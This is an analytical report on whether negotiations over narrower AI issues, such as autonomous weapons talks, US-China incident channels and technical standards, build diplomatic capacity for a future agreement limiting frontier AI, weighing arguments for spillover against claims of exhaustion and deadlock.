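# Whether negotiating over lower-stakes AI issues builds capacity for governing higher-stakes ones

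## The question and what would count as an answer

Governments are negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) in several places, mostly on limited issues such as weapons that choose their own targets, an emergency line between two capitals, or the wording of a technical standard. No agreement yet limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Diplomats and researchers disagree about whether the limited talks bring such an agreement closer. Some expect the talks to train the people and set up the channels that later negotiators will need. Others expect them to exhaust negotiators and harden deadlocks. Still others expect them to change nothing, because governments follow their national interest whatever they have practised.

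They disagree about spillover, meaning any effect that negotiating one issue has on the chance or quality of agreement on another. Spillover can be positive or negative.

### Weapons talks, confidence-building and standards

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the convention's main text holds general provisions, while the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, which states can add to when a new weapon appears. One of the five protocols so far, from 1995, banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous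 weapons since 2017, and in 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven principles to guide its further work.

The CCW decides by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define consensus as the absence of objection, which is less than unanimity because a state can let a text pass while putting on record that it dislikes much of it. But a single formal objection stops a decision, so every state has a veto in practice. In the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that works the same way, governments can stay silent while one delegation objects, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them share its view. The CCW uses consensus more by habit than by legal requirement. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, points out that the rules of procedure name no voting method and that UN lawyers advised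 in 1995 that the conference could choose a different one. It has not done so, and in November 2026 objections from the United States and Russia left the experts with two more years of talks and no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Confidence-building measures are limited steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals, such as a hotline between heads of state, advance notice of a missile test, an invitation to watch the other side's manoeuvres, or an exchange of students between war colleges. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* lists dozens of them. The list also includes caps on the number of weapons in use, but it makes sense to exclude those from the definition, because otherwise the claim that confidence-building leads to caps on weapons would be true by definition.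 UNODA makes a version of that claim, taking positive spillover for granted when it says these measures "can facilitate arms limitations and disarmament".

In standards bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, experts from many countries agree on technical specifications, which bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them. A proposal goes ahead if a simple majority of the committee's participating members approve it and at least five of them nominate experts. A working group then writes drafts. According to ISO, its members "act as independent experts, not national delegates". National bodies vote at the end. A text passes if two-thirds of the participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it, so no country can block a standard alone. ISO's AI committee dates from 2017. ISO lists the American national standards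 institute as the committee's secretariat, and the OECD, the European Commission and the Partnership on AI among the dozens of organisations in liaison with it.

### What an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover

One detailed draft gives an idea of how far these processes are from a limit on the strongest systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. It would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP and allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. Because better algorithms would let developers get more out of the same computation, the draft also restricts some research, including research that would make violations harder to detect. A US-China executive council, open to other countries later, would be in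 charge, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Sanctions and visa bans would put pressure on states that don't join.

The proposal depends on verification, and its case that verification is practical rests on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Research is harder to monitor than hardware, so for research the draft turns to interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses how to monitor research and warns that published work on verification could also help people evade it.

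This is an ambitious design, meant to stop progress towards superintelligence altogether. Governments might settle for much less, such as shared safety tests or a duty to report dangerous results. But any agreement that limits what a state may build would need an agreed definition of what is limited, a way to check compliance, and a place to take disputes. Earlier work could help with these, if it has been done.

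### Two meanings of "stakes"

People who call one AI issue lower-stakes than another may mean that it could do less harm to the world, or that a state would give up less by agreeing to limits on it. Issues often rank differently on these two measures, as a rough placing of five issues shows.

| Issue | Harm it could do to the world | What a state gives up by agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed: estimates run from unlawful killings to mass casualties | Much, for states that build them |
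| AI in nuclear command | Extreme: a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war | Little, as long as no government wants a machine to decide |
| Incident reporting | As large as the incident that goes unreported | Some secrecy, no capability |
| Technical standards | Mostly small and indirect | Little, apart from commercial advantage |
| Limits on frontier AI | Extreme, in the view of those who propose limits | Very much: military, economic and scientific advantage |

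Nuclear command is the clearest case of high harm and low concession. A government that never wanted to delegate the launch decision gives up almost nothing by promising to keep a human in charge of it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used similar reasoning about the wider promise Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made in Shenzhen in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military decisions. He said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he insisted that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. The promise doesn't require giving up that lead, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

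Incident reporting requires a little more of governments. The incident channel is a direct line that one government uses to warn another of a serious AI incident. It doesn't restrict any AI system, but a government that uses it admits to a rival that something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi had already agreed to a channel for AI safety in September 2026, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

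Autonomous weapons fit the label "lower-stakes" worst of all. If "stakes" means what states would have to concede, the label is plainly wrong for the states that matter most. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as wanting a freer hand to develop such weapons. If it means potential harm, the same report says that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups frame the issue as an existential one. People on their side can point out that a small armed drone is cheap and needs no soldier to steer it, so a few people could release thousands of them and kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Sceptics answer that small drones have a short range and that defences will improve along with them. The label can still be defended by comparing autonomous weapons with superintelligence, but that comparison persuades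 only those who already believe that superintelligence could end human civilisation.

Two governments that sign an agreement they both already wanted get practice in drafting and in meeting one another, but not in giving up an advantage, which is the hard part of any limit on frontier AI. A successful agreement on nuclear command, however terrible the danger it addressed, is therefore weak evidence of how the same governments would bargain over a cap on training. Negotiations over autonomous weapons are closer practice because they require governments to give up an advantage, but they are more likely to fail for the same reason.

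### What a negotiation can leave behind

Governance capacity is whatever a negotiation produces that can be used later. It consists of channels, people, shared terms, procedures and trust. An outsider can trace some of these much more easily than others.

Channels are the hotlines, committees and regular meetings through which governments reach each other. Evidence of carry-over would be a record of governments using a channel set up for one purpose to settle something else. The existence of a channel proves little, because two governments with embassies can open a new one in weeks if both want it. An existing channel is more useful when time is short, or when relations are so bad that asking for new talks would look like weakness.

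Delegation lists are the first place to look for evidence that people carry capacity from one negotiation to another. If the officials who negotiated over autonomous weapons turn up in talks on frontier AI, they may have brought useful experience with them. But the foreign ministry may also have only a handful of arms control specialists and send them to everything. Better evidence would be a veteran doing something a newcomer would have bungled, such as repairing a draft overnight because she remembered which phrase the other side had refused years before. In standards work, the people are often engineers with no diplomatic post, so the evidence would be governments calling on them later.

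Shared terms are the easiest to trace, since anyone can compare two texts. In UN disarmament, according to Ebo and Prizeman, negotiators treat wording from a consensus outcome as "agreed language", which later talks can reuse without reopening it. Wording is less likely to be treated this way if it passed by a vote or if a state dissociated itself from it. So the consensus rule causes deadlock, but the few texts adopted under it stay in use longer. Even so, in the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, Ebo and Prizeman found that states now reject a significant share of the old nuclear disarmament language as out of date.

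Procedures range from voting rules to inspections. When the parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons wrote rules for their meetings, they broadly followed the NPT's rule that a two-thirds majority can decide if all efforts at consensus fail, but left out the 48-hour delay the NPT rules require before such a vote. This borrowing is easy to document, but by early 2026 neither group of states had ever used the rule to adopt a substantive decision. A frontier AI agreement would benefit more from an inspection method that rivals had already tried on each other and corrected.

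Trust is the hardest to observe. Leaders can easily declare mutual confidence, and do so after most summits, so the evidence would have to come from how governments act. A government would have to accept a term it had earlier refused, or settle for lighter checks, after watching the other side keep a smaller promise. Little else between them could have changed in the meantime, which is rarely the case.

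What carries over from earlier negotiations can also make later ones harder. Officials may bring a grudge or a talent for obstruction, and a new forum that copies the consensus rule also copies the veto it gives each member. When a person, phrase or rule from an earlier negotiation reappears in a later one, we need further evidence to tell whether it helped.

### Sequence and cause

In many arms control cases, a modest agreement came before a larger one, but both may have had the same cause. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. Both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments into wanting several kinds of agreement. The order of events alone cannot show that the hotline helped bring about the test ban. Causation may even run the other way, when leaders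 who have already decided on a large agreement start with a small one because it is ready sooner.

This is made worse because historians write books about negotiations that ended in treaties, but few about hotlines that led nowhere. The UN's repository of confidence-building measures has a similar slant by design. UNODA says it holds "the most tested and trusted measures", which is useful to negotiators looking for ideas but doesn't help in counting failures.

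An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose rival governments concluded forty small agreements and ten large ones, and a different small agreement preceded each large one. Someone who studied only the large agreements would find a forerunner every time and miss the thirty small agreements that had no sequel. Even knowing that one in four small agreements preceded a large one tells us little without a comparison. If nearly every pair of rivals has some small agreement, nearly every large agreement will have a forerunner, whether or not the forerunner contributed anything.

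Counting cases therefore cannot settle the question, and few cases are comparable anyway. It is more useful to examine what each later agreement used from earlier negotiations that it would otherwise have lacked. Most claims of spillover show that something was used, but not that it was unavailable elsewhere. The nuclear ban treaty, for example, took its voting rule from an earlier treaty, but a competent lawyer could have drafted the same rule in an afternoon. A later agreement that relied on inspectors who had taken ten years to train, or on data that only a decade of joint measurement could supply, would meet both conditions. For negative spillover, the test is whether the earlier negotiations left the later negotiators with less time, staff or willingness than they would otherwise have had.

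The answer will often be a matter of degree. Governments that need a channel or a definition can usually produce one eventually, so earlier talks save them time. A year's delay may make little difference to the text of a landmine treaty. But the leading AI systems can change a good deal in a year, and a definition or an inspection method that arrives late may apply to systems that developers have already replaced.

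## The case that small agreements prepare the way for large ones

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. In 2020 he argued that regulating autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run, and precedent" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought rival powers would one day have to coordinate over AGI, and that the methods and institutions for doing so would take time to develop and would have to build on earlier work. He told people worried about AGI that they were neglecting this chance for governments to start practising.

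### Autonomous weapons as practice

Aguirre's case rests on the similarities between weapons development and AGI. Competitors have reason to race in both, and a country that fears coming second is tempted to skip safety work. Armed forces are bound to take part in weapons development and may well take part in developing AGI. Both involve secrecy, partly because published details could help someone do harm. In both, it is also unclear who is responsible when a system does something nobody ordered.

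Autonomous weapons and AGI also both raise the problem of control. An officer wants to know what her own weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict it can exploit it. Armies that build weapons to fight other weapons therefore have a motive to make them less predictable, and the fighting could become too fast for anyone to intervene. The danger comes from the weapons' incompetence at first and from their competence later, and Aguirre expected the same of AGI.

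He chose a military subject although a civilian one would have been easier. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, tends to leave military questions out because agreement is easier without them, and so do standards bodies and the EU's regulators. But the worst AGI race he could imagine would be about national interest and military power, and diplomats who had only discussed civilian AI would have had no practice with either.

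Yet Aguirre also thought talks on autonomous weapons could succeed. He called them the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to coordinate successfully, since most AI researchers opposed the weapons, the public disliked them and few interest groups were lobbying for them. A critic whose exchange with him appears in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* disagreed. The critic wrote that defence companies could start lobbying at any time, and that civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity would surely be easier to agree on. Aguirre replied that if those agreements were easier, they were probably also worth less, because hardly anyone cared about them. He wanted proof that states could agree on something their armed forces cared about.

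The same qualities that make the weapons good practice also make agreement less likely, though this was perhaps less true in 2020, when hardly anyone had used them. The critic warned that agreement would get harder as the weapons proved useful in battle, and the war in Ukraine seems to be confirming this. In September 2026 Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor, said a Russian drone that appeared to use AI had chosen its own target the month before and killed three Ukrainians, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. Two months later the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

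The critic also asked whether the 1997 treaty banning landmines had taught anything useful for AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the better comparison and that governments had learned from it how to handle a dangerous technology together. The convention does offer a precedent for agreeing to ban a whole class of weapons, but it also shows the risk of doing so without verification. It set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

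Another reader put the chance at 30% or more that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of work on science, engineering or profitable services, and he doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that. His objection looks stronger now. Aguirre agreed that this could happen. He said that if AGI developed slowly, or firmly in the private sector, governing autonomous weapons would be less relevant and work at bodies such as the OECD much more relevant. Since nobody knew how AGI would develop, he wanted to prepare for several possibilities.

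Private companies now build the strongest AI systems. This weakens the case for using weapons talks as practice, though less than Aguirre's concession implies. He expected governments and armed forces to be secondary if companies led, but they no longer are. The heads of two leading AI companies have asked the UN Security Council for help, and the American and Chinese presidents discuss AI at their summits. An agreement on frontier AI would have to cover commercial products that governments regard as a matter of national security, and neither the OECD nor the weapons talks have prepared anyone for that combination.

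The same reader worried that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill that a more important treaty would need. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was in fixed supply. He offered no evidence either way, but his intuition was that each agreement creates precedents and mechanisms for others. He allowed that goodwill might work more like political capital, which a party has to spend.

### Amodei's proposal to the Security Council

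Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, addressed the Security Council by video on 23 September 2026. He proposed that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Systems for verifying one another's commitments would come next, followed by a global alert system.

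News reports differ on how firm the sequence was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, also reports that Amodei asked the Council to start with narrow agreements. But Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three areas for cooperation in no particular order, and in its account the third combines a notification system for serious incidents with common standards for testing models. Amodei clearly wanted narrow agreements first, but the order of the rest is less certain.

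Most governments would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban, because they have already renounced biological weapons. Its value to later negotiators would depend on how it is verified. To check that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, inspectors need access to the model and tests that both sides trust. They would need much the same things to enforce a limit on how capable a model may be. A ban that is easy to accept could therefore lead to the development of tools that a much more demanding agreement requires, which is probably the best argument for Amodei's order. The argument fails if governments sign the ban without inspections, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

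The alert system comes last in Roytburg's account, but the United States and China took it up first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and Trump and Xi agreed on their AI safety channel before the end of the month. A warning line requires less of each government than an inspection, so it unsurprisingly came first.

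Others at the meeting asked for parts of the same groundwork. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted shared ways to measure what models can do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", according to KSL. The companies also have commercial reasons for what they propose. Roytburg points out that rich companies with closed models could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies released new models in the week after they first called for pacing the frontier.

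### Chinese proposals for narrow cooperation

Several Chinese scholars also want to start small, though they are less committed to reaching a large agreement eventually. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in May 2026 that a sweeping US-China framework was "unrealistic". She preferred narrow issues on which the two countries' interests overlap. Her examples, collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, include technical exchanges on evaluating models' safety, exercises in which both sides work through a crisis scenario, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. A longer paper from the center makes the same case for "incremental trust-building" and cites the hotlines and arms control agreements of the Cold War.

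In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao says the two countries could "begin" with narrow issues, but also that they should do so rather than aim for comprehensive agreements. She may mean that narrow work is the first step towards a treaty on frontier AI, or equally that it is all rivals can manage and is worth having for its own sake. The subtitle says that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, which fits the second reading better.

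Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes a more definite progression. He starts from Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries could bring in Britain, France and Russia and take the principle to the UN. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons, although Sun's essay for Tsinghua CISS suggests that unofficial expert talks, known as Track 2, should first work out which ones. Meanwhile, specialists would make the original agreement more detailed by dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and looking for the risk at each one. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two sides would have to discuss which uses are acceptable.

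That would be a harder test than the 2024 statement. Governments can promise that a human will decide without revealing anything secret, but going through a command system step by step would reveal a good deal about how it works. If the two governments did this, they would have practised telling a rival about systems they would rather hide, which limits on frontier AI also require.

In the same collection of expert views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on incident reporting and ways of testing models, provided they are reciprocal and limited to high-risk issues. She doesn't want AI security to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Her position is awkward for people who recommend small agreements as a first step, since some governments may sign one precisely because they expect it to stay small. Those governments may hesitate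 if its supporters advertise it as the start of something bigger.

Western and regional institutes have made similar suggestions. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the 2024 statement may matter most because it proved major powers could agree on the subject at all. As a first step towards talks on strategic stability, the article proposes that one side share its analysis of a particular AI-related system and let the other correct it. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* proposes a promise not to attack the AI inside each other's nuclear command systems and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned craft. Yang reported that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that governments and industry should turn to pragmatic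 dialogue because a global convention on AI in warfare was unlikely soon.

### Confidence-building measures and what became of them

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, drew up an early list of remedies in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They feared that armed forces would misread each other's AI systems or lose control of their own in a crisis. Some of the remedies involved only communication, such as meetings between experts and public declarations about how a country tests its systems. Others would change how armed forces operate. They could mark autonomous craft so that others recognise them, keep such craft out of agreed areas, or adopt rules for encounters at sea and in the air like those of the Cold War navies. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed that nuclear powers commit to strict human control over launch decisions.

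Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues (2023) described six measures for general-purpose models in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a workshop run by OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The measures were crisis hotlines, incident sharing, documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, labels that show where content came from, joint red teaming and exercises, and dataset and evaluation sharing. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Companies could carry out several of the six measures without waiting for a government.

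Human control over nuclear weapons has progressed furthest. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding pledge that included it, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Later that year, Xi and Biden made a similar commitment. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 is similar to the hotline. Leading AI companies routinely publish documents about their new models, and they began doing so without a treaty. So far, the United States and China have adopted only measures from the less demanding end of both lists. This is consistent with small steps preparing the way for larger ones, but also with the two governments wanting only small steps.

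Recent proposals pay more attention to which kinds of technical work are safe to share. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, leak secrets or give a partner an opening to do harm. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues found that these risks vary widely between areas, and that verification methods and shared protocols are suitable for cooperation. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, points out that the Cold War rivals worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques. He thinks the United States and China could likewise compare ways of red teaming models for biological and chemical weapons risks.

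The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a more cautious reason for doing this work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow down automated AI research through international coordination. IFP responded by recommending that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It calls the benefit "option value". Even if the preparation doesn't make either government more willing to accept limits, they will have guidelines and verification measures ready if something else does, such as a frightening accident.

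### The older theory

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, developed the general idea in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought plans for a world constitution would fail because they required states to give up sovereignty all at once. He proposed separate international agencies for railways, shipping, aviation, health and other practical tasks, each with the membership and powers its task required. He expected that people would come to depend on the agencies and that governments would have less reason to fight as the network grew. This theory, known as functionalism, fits standards bodies better than weapons talks. Mitrany wanted to begin where politics mattered least, but Aguirre rejected that starting point for AGI because it leaves out what rivals would fight about.

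Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, thought governments needed more pressure to extend their cooperation. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had put those industries under a common authority. He found that cooperation in one sector could create problems that only cooperation in another would solve. For example, railways charged extra for freight that crossed a border, so a common market in steel could not work properly until governments also dealt with freight rates. Trade unions, business associations and political parties also learned to take their demands to the new authority and acquired an interest in its growth. Haas called this "spillover", using the word more narrowly than this report does.

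The theory had limits even in Europe, which was close to an ideal setting for it. In 1954, two years after the coal and steel authority started work, the French parliament refused to ratify a common European army. Economic integration revived with the treaties of 1957, but in the 1960s Charles de Gaulle showed that a determined national leader could hold it up. In 1975 Haas himself published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Spillover had worked between neighbouring economic sectors among allies, but it had not extended to defence.

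Haas's reasoning can still apply to an AI incident channel. Two governments that promise to report serious incidents have to decide what counts as one, which is why Bengio asked for a definition. They may then need comparable tests to judge how dangerous the model involved is, and then some access to check the results. Each of these needs gives them a reason to extend the arrangement. But they could also stop using the channel, since no groups like Haas's steelmakers and trade unions depend on it.

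Johannes Urpelainen's *A model of dynamic climate governance* (2013) focuses on domestic politics. A government may be unable to promise deep cuts in emissions because opponents of the cuts are too strong. It can still pass a modest measure, such as support for renewable energy, which creates companies and jobs that depend on climate policy. Their owners and workers then lobby for more, and the government can make a promise that was impossible ten years earlier. A small agreement on AI might similarly create testing companies and government safety institutes with an interest in the next one. But testing companies profit from tests, so they might resist a ban that would eliminate their work.

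### What each mechanism predicts

These arguments involve six different mechanisms, and each would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | What the first negotiation must provide | What should follow if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Hard bargaining, even if it ends without a treaty | The same people return and avoid their earlier mistakes |
| Precedent | An adopted text | Later negotiators reuse it, or cite it as proof that agreement is possible |
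| Functional pressure | A working arrangement with a gap in it | Governments extend it to fill the gap, and reach neighbouring issues before distant ones |
| Supporters at home | Money, jobs or authority for some group | That group lobbies for the next step, usually after some years |
| Trust | A promise worth breaking, and visible compliance | The other side accepts a term that it had refused |
| Ready-made tools | Inspection methods that work | Agreement comes faster once governments want it, and not at all if they don't |

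The mechanisms differ most in what they imply about failed talks. Negotiators can learn from talks that collapse, so years of deadlock in Geneva need not undermine the case for practice. A useful precedent requires an adopted text, and a long public failure may set an unhelpful one. Aguirre claimed both benefits for autonomous weapons in the same phrase, calling the issue a "dry-run" and a "precedent", but only the second benefit depends on reaching a treaty.

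A promise that both sides already wanted to make sets a good precedent, as Chatham House's view of the 2024 statement suggests, but it does little for trust. A government that had no wish to break its promise reveals nothing about whether it can be trusted by keeping it. Game theorists who model starting small run into the same problem.

These mechanisms also work at different speeds. Urpelainen's supporters need years to organise, and Haas's functional pressure builds only once an arrangement is running and people have noticed what it lacks. Amodei told the Council that AI might match what he calls "a country of geniuses" within one or two years. If he is even roughly right, domestic support and most functional pressure will probably come too late to affect the first agreement on frontier AI. A definition or an inspection method could be ready in time if technical teams start on it now.

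People who agree that small steps help might therefore start in different places. Autonomous weapons are still the obvious choice for practice in giving up an advantage. An incident channel is more useful to someone counting on functional pressure, and joint research on verification makes sense even for a government that doubts its rival will ever agree to limits.

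## The cases against: talks that exhaust, and talks that change nothing

People who doubt that small agreements lead to large ones argue either that lower-stakes talks do damage or that they change nothing because national interest decides the outcome. Critics sometimes make both arguments at once, but talks that change nothing can hardly wreck a later agreement. Only the first argument gives critics much reason to want fewer talks or a better forum, since talks that change nothing do little harm beyond their travel costs.

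### Too many meetings and too few people

Hardly anyone defends all the arguments that talks do harm. Most of these arguments come from campaigners and researchers who have lost patience with one forum and want governments to negotiate elsewhere.

The simplest complaint is that there are too few negotiators for the number of meetings. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes an "already crowded calendar". As Oweke recounts in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi since 2023, and Switzerland will host another in 2027. The UN added a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. UNESCO, the OECD and the UN's telecommunications agency also run AI initiatives with overlapping mandates. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance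 Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that this lets governments "forum shop" for the venue that suits them, while African states without a common position negotiate one by one with much larger blocs.

Arms control has a similar calendar. According to the schedule kept by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty met in Geneva in the last full week of August 2026, the experts on autonomous weapons met the next week, and a preparatory committee for the CCW's review conference met the week after that. A small diplomatic mission may have one person to cover all three. The UN is also short of money. In February 2025 the Secretary-General wrote to member states about a "liquidity crisis", in a letter that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) passed on to them in April. Some members were not paying in full, others paid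 late, and the reserves meant to cover the gaps were running down.

These facts make exhaustion plausible, but they don't show that one set of talks has taken people away from another. Small states can also reduce their workload by speaking through a bloc, as Oweke's job shows, or by signing a joint statement, as Nauru, Kiribati and Lesotho did when Brazil spoke for 42 states on autonomous weapons in September 2025. Back-to-back meetings may be tiring, but they save flights. A frontier AI agreement also needs the consent of the United States and China more than that of small states. Both have plenty of diplomats, though perhaps few who also understand the latest models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political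 and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. If lower-stakes talks kept the few suitable experts in Washington and Beijing busy, that would be more serious than an overworked mission in Geneva, but also much harder to see from outside.

The best evidence of fatigue comes from the CCW. Its annual meeting in November 2025 shrank from three planned days to one and lasted 31 minutes. The Ugandan diplomat who presided had accepted the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short. The Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate a president for the following year's review conference, and it seemed hard to find anyone else. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, was not surprised. She attributes the reluctance to obstruction by some states, which had spent past meetings refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or keeping observers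 out, and she doesn't mention the budget. Whatever its cause, the reluctance didn't make governments less ambitious. A year later, a clear majority at the review conference backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to do it in one year.

Crowding can also spoil a meeting for everyone there. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the New Delhi summit, where Indian officials expected a quarter of a million visitors, would produce no meaningful agreement because it had "too many agendas". The Bletchley summit had focused on safety and security, but by 2026 those topics were competing for attention with promises to spread AI faster. Before the UN's Global Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) cautioned against "two days of scripted national statements". CADE's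 *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came. If each had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than thirteen hours.

Chatham House recommends more small meetings, where scientists and regional groups would work out solutions among themselves and build trust in them before taking them to the big summits. People who favour small steps can accept the whole complaint about crowded summits without giving up their theory, because they don't consider a summit with a quarter of a million visitors a small step.

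### Delay, weak wording and the comfort of a process

A government that wants no rules may still join talks about them, especially where it has a veto. Russia told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the CCW's expert group was the "optimal platform" for discussing autonomous weapons, according to an unofficial transcript published by the UN. At the November 2026 review conference, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

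Russia's conduct fits a strategy of delay, but a government could also sincerely prefer discussion to a treaty. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). A government that blocked progress inside a forum and then insisted that nobody take the subject elsewhere would provide stronger evidence of deliberate delay. Delay does harm only if the other states would otherwise have moved faster. If they could have written a treaty without Russia but chose to wait, part of the delay was their own decision.

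Weak wording is a longer-lasting problem. The review conference began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol. To keep the support of Russia and the United States, the majority gave up one term after another through the last night, until the text said only that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Because UN disarmament negotiators reuse agreed language, restoring the word "negotiate" would mean reopening a text that every government accepted. Earlier drafts had also suggested that an instrument would mainly clarify or codify existing law. Such wording could do more damage than the loss of "negotiate", because opponents of new rules could later quote it as proof that states had found the existing ones sufficient.

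But governments do sometimes replace weak rules. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes two examples. Under the world trade rules of 1947, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, because its adoption required consensus. Governments reversed this when they created the World Trade Organization, and a ruling now stands unless everyone, including the winner, rejects it. In shipping, a regime that began in 1954 limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the required certificate. Almost every owner complied. Still, the oil rules took 24 years to improve and the trade rules nearly half a century, which is too slow for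 anyone who expects AI to change greatly within two years.

A public failure may also persuade people that agreement is impossible. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome in November "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Paul Hannon, commenting on Løvold's report, wrote that the CCW had achieved nothing of substance since 1995. That is too harsh, since its members adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Yet both Hannon and Løvold had given up on the forum rather than the subject. Hannon still believed in a treaty on autonomous weapons but thought the way to it did "not lead through the CCW", and Løvold concluded that serious states would have to go elsewhere.

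The UN's work on AI may provide a clearer test. Member states will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the Global Dialogue, sometime between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke thinks they could then start work on a legal instrument, or judge the new institutions ineffective and end the UN's AI mandate. If they ended it because the Dialogue had disappointed them, the Dialogue's failure would also have ended the UN's other work on AI.

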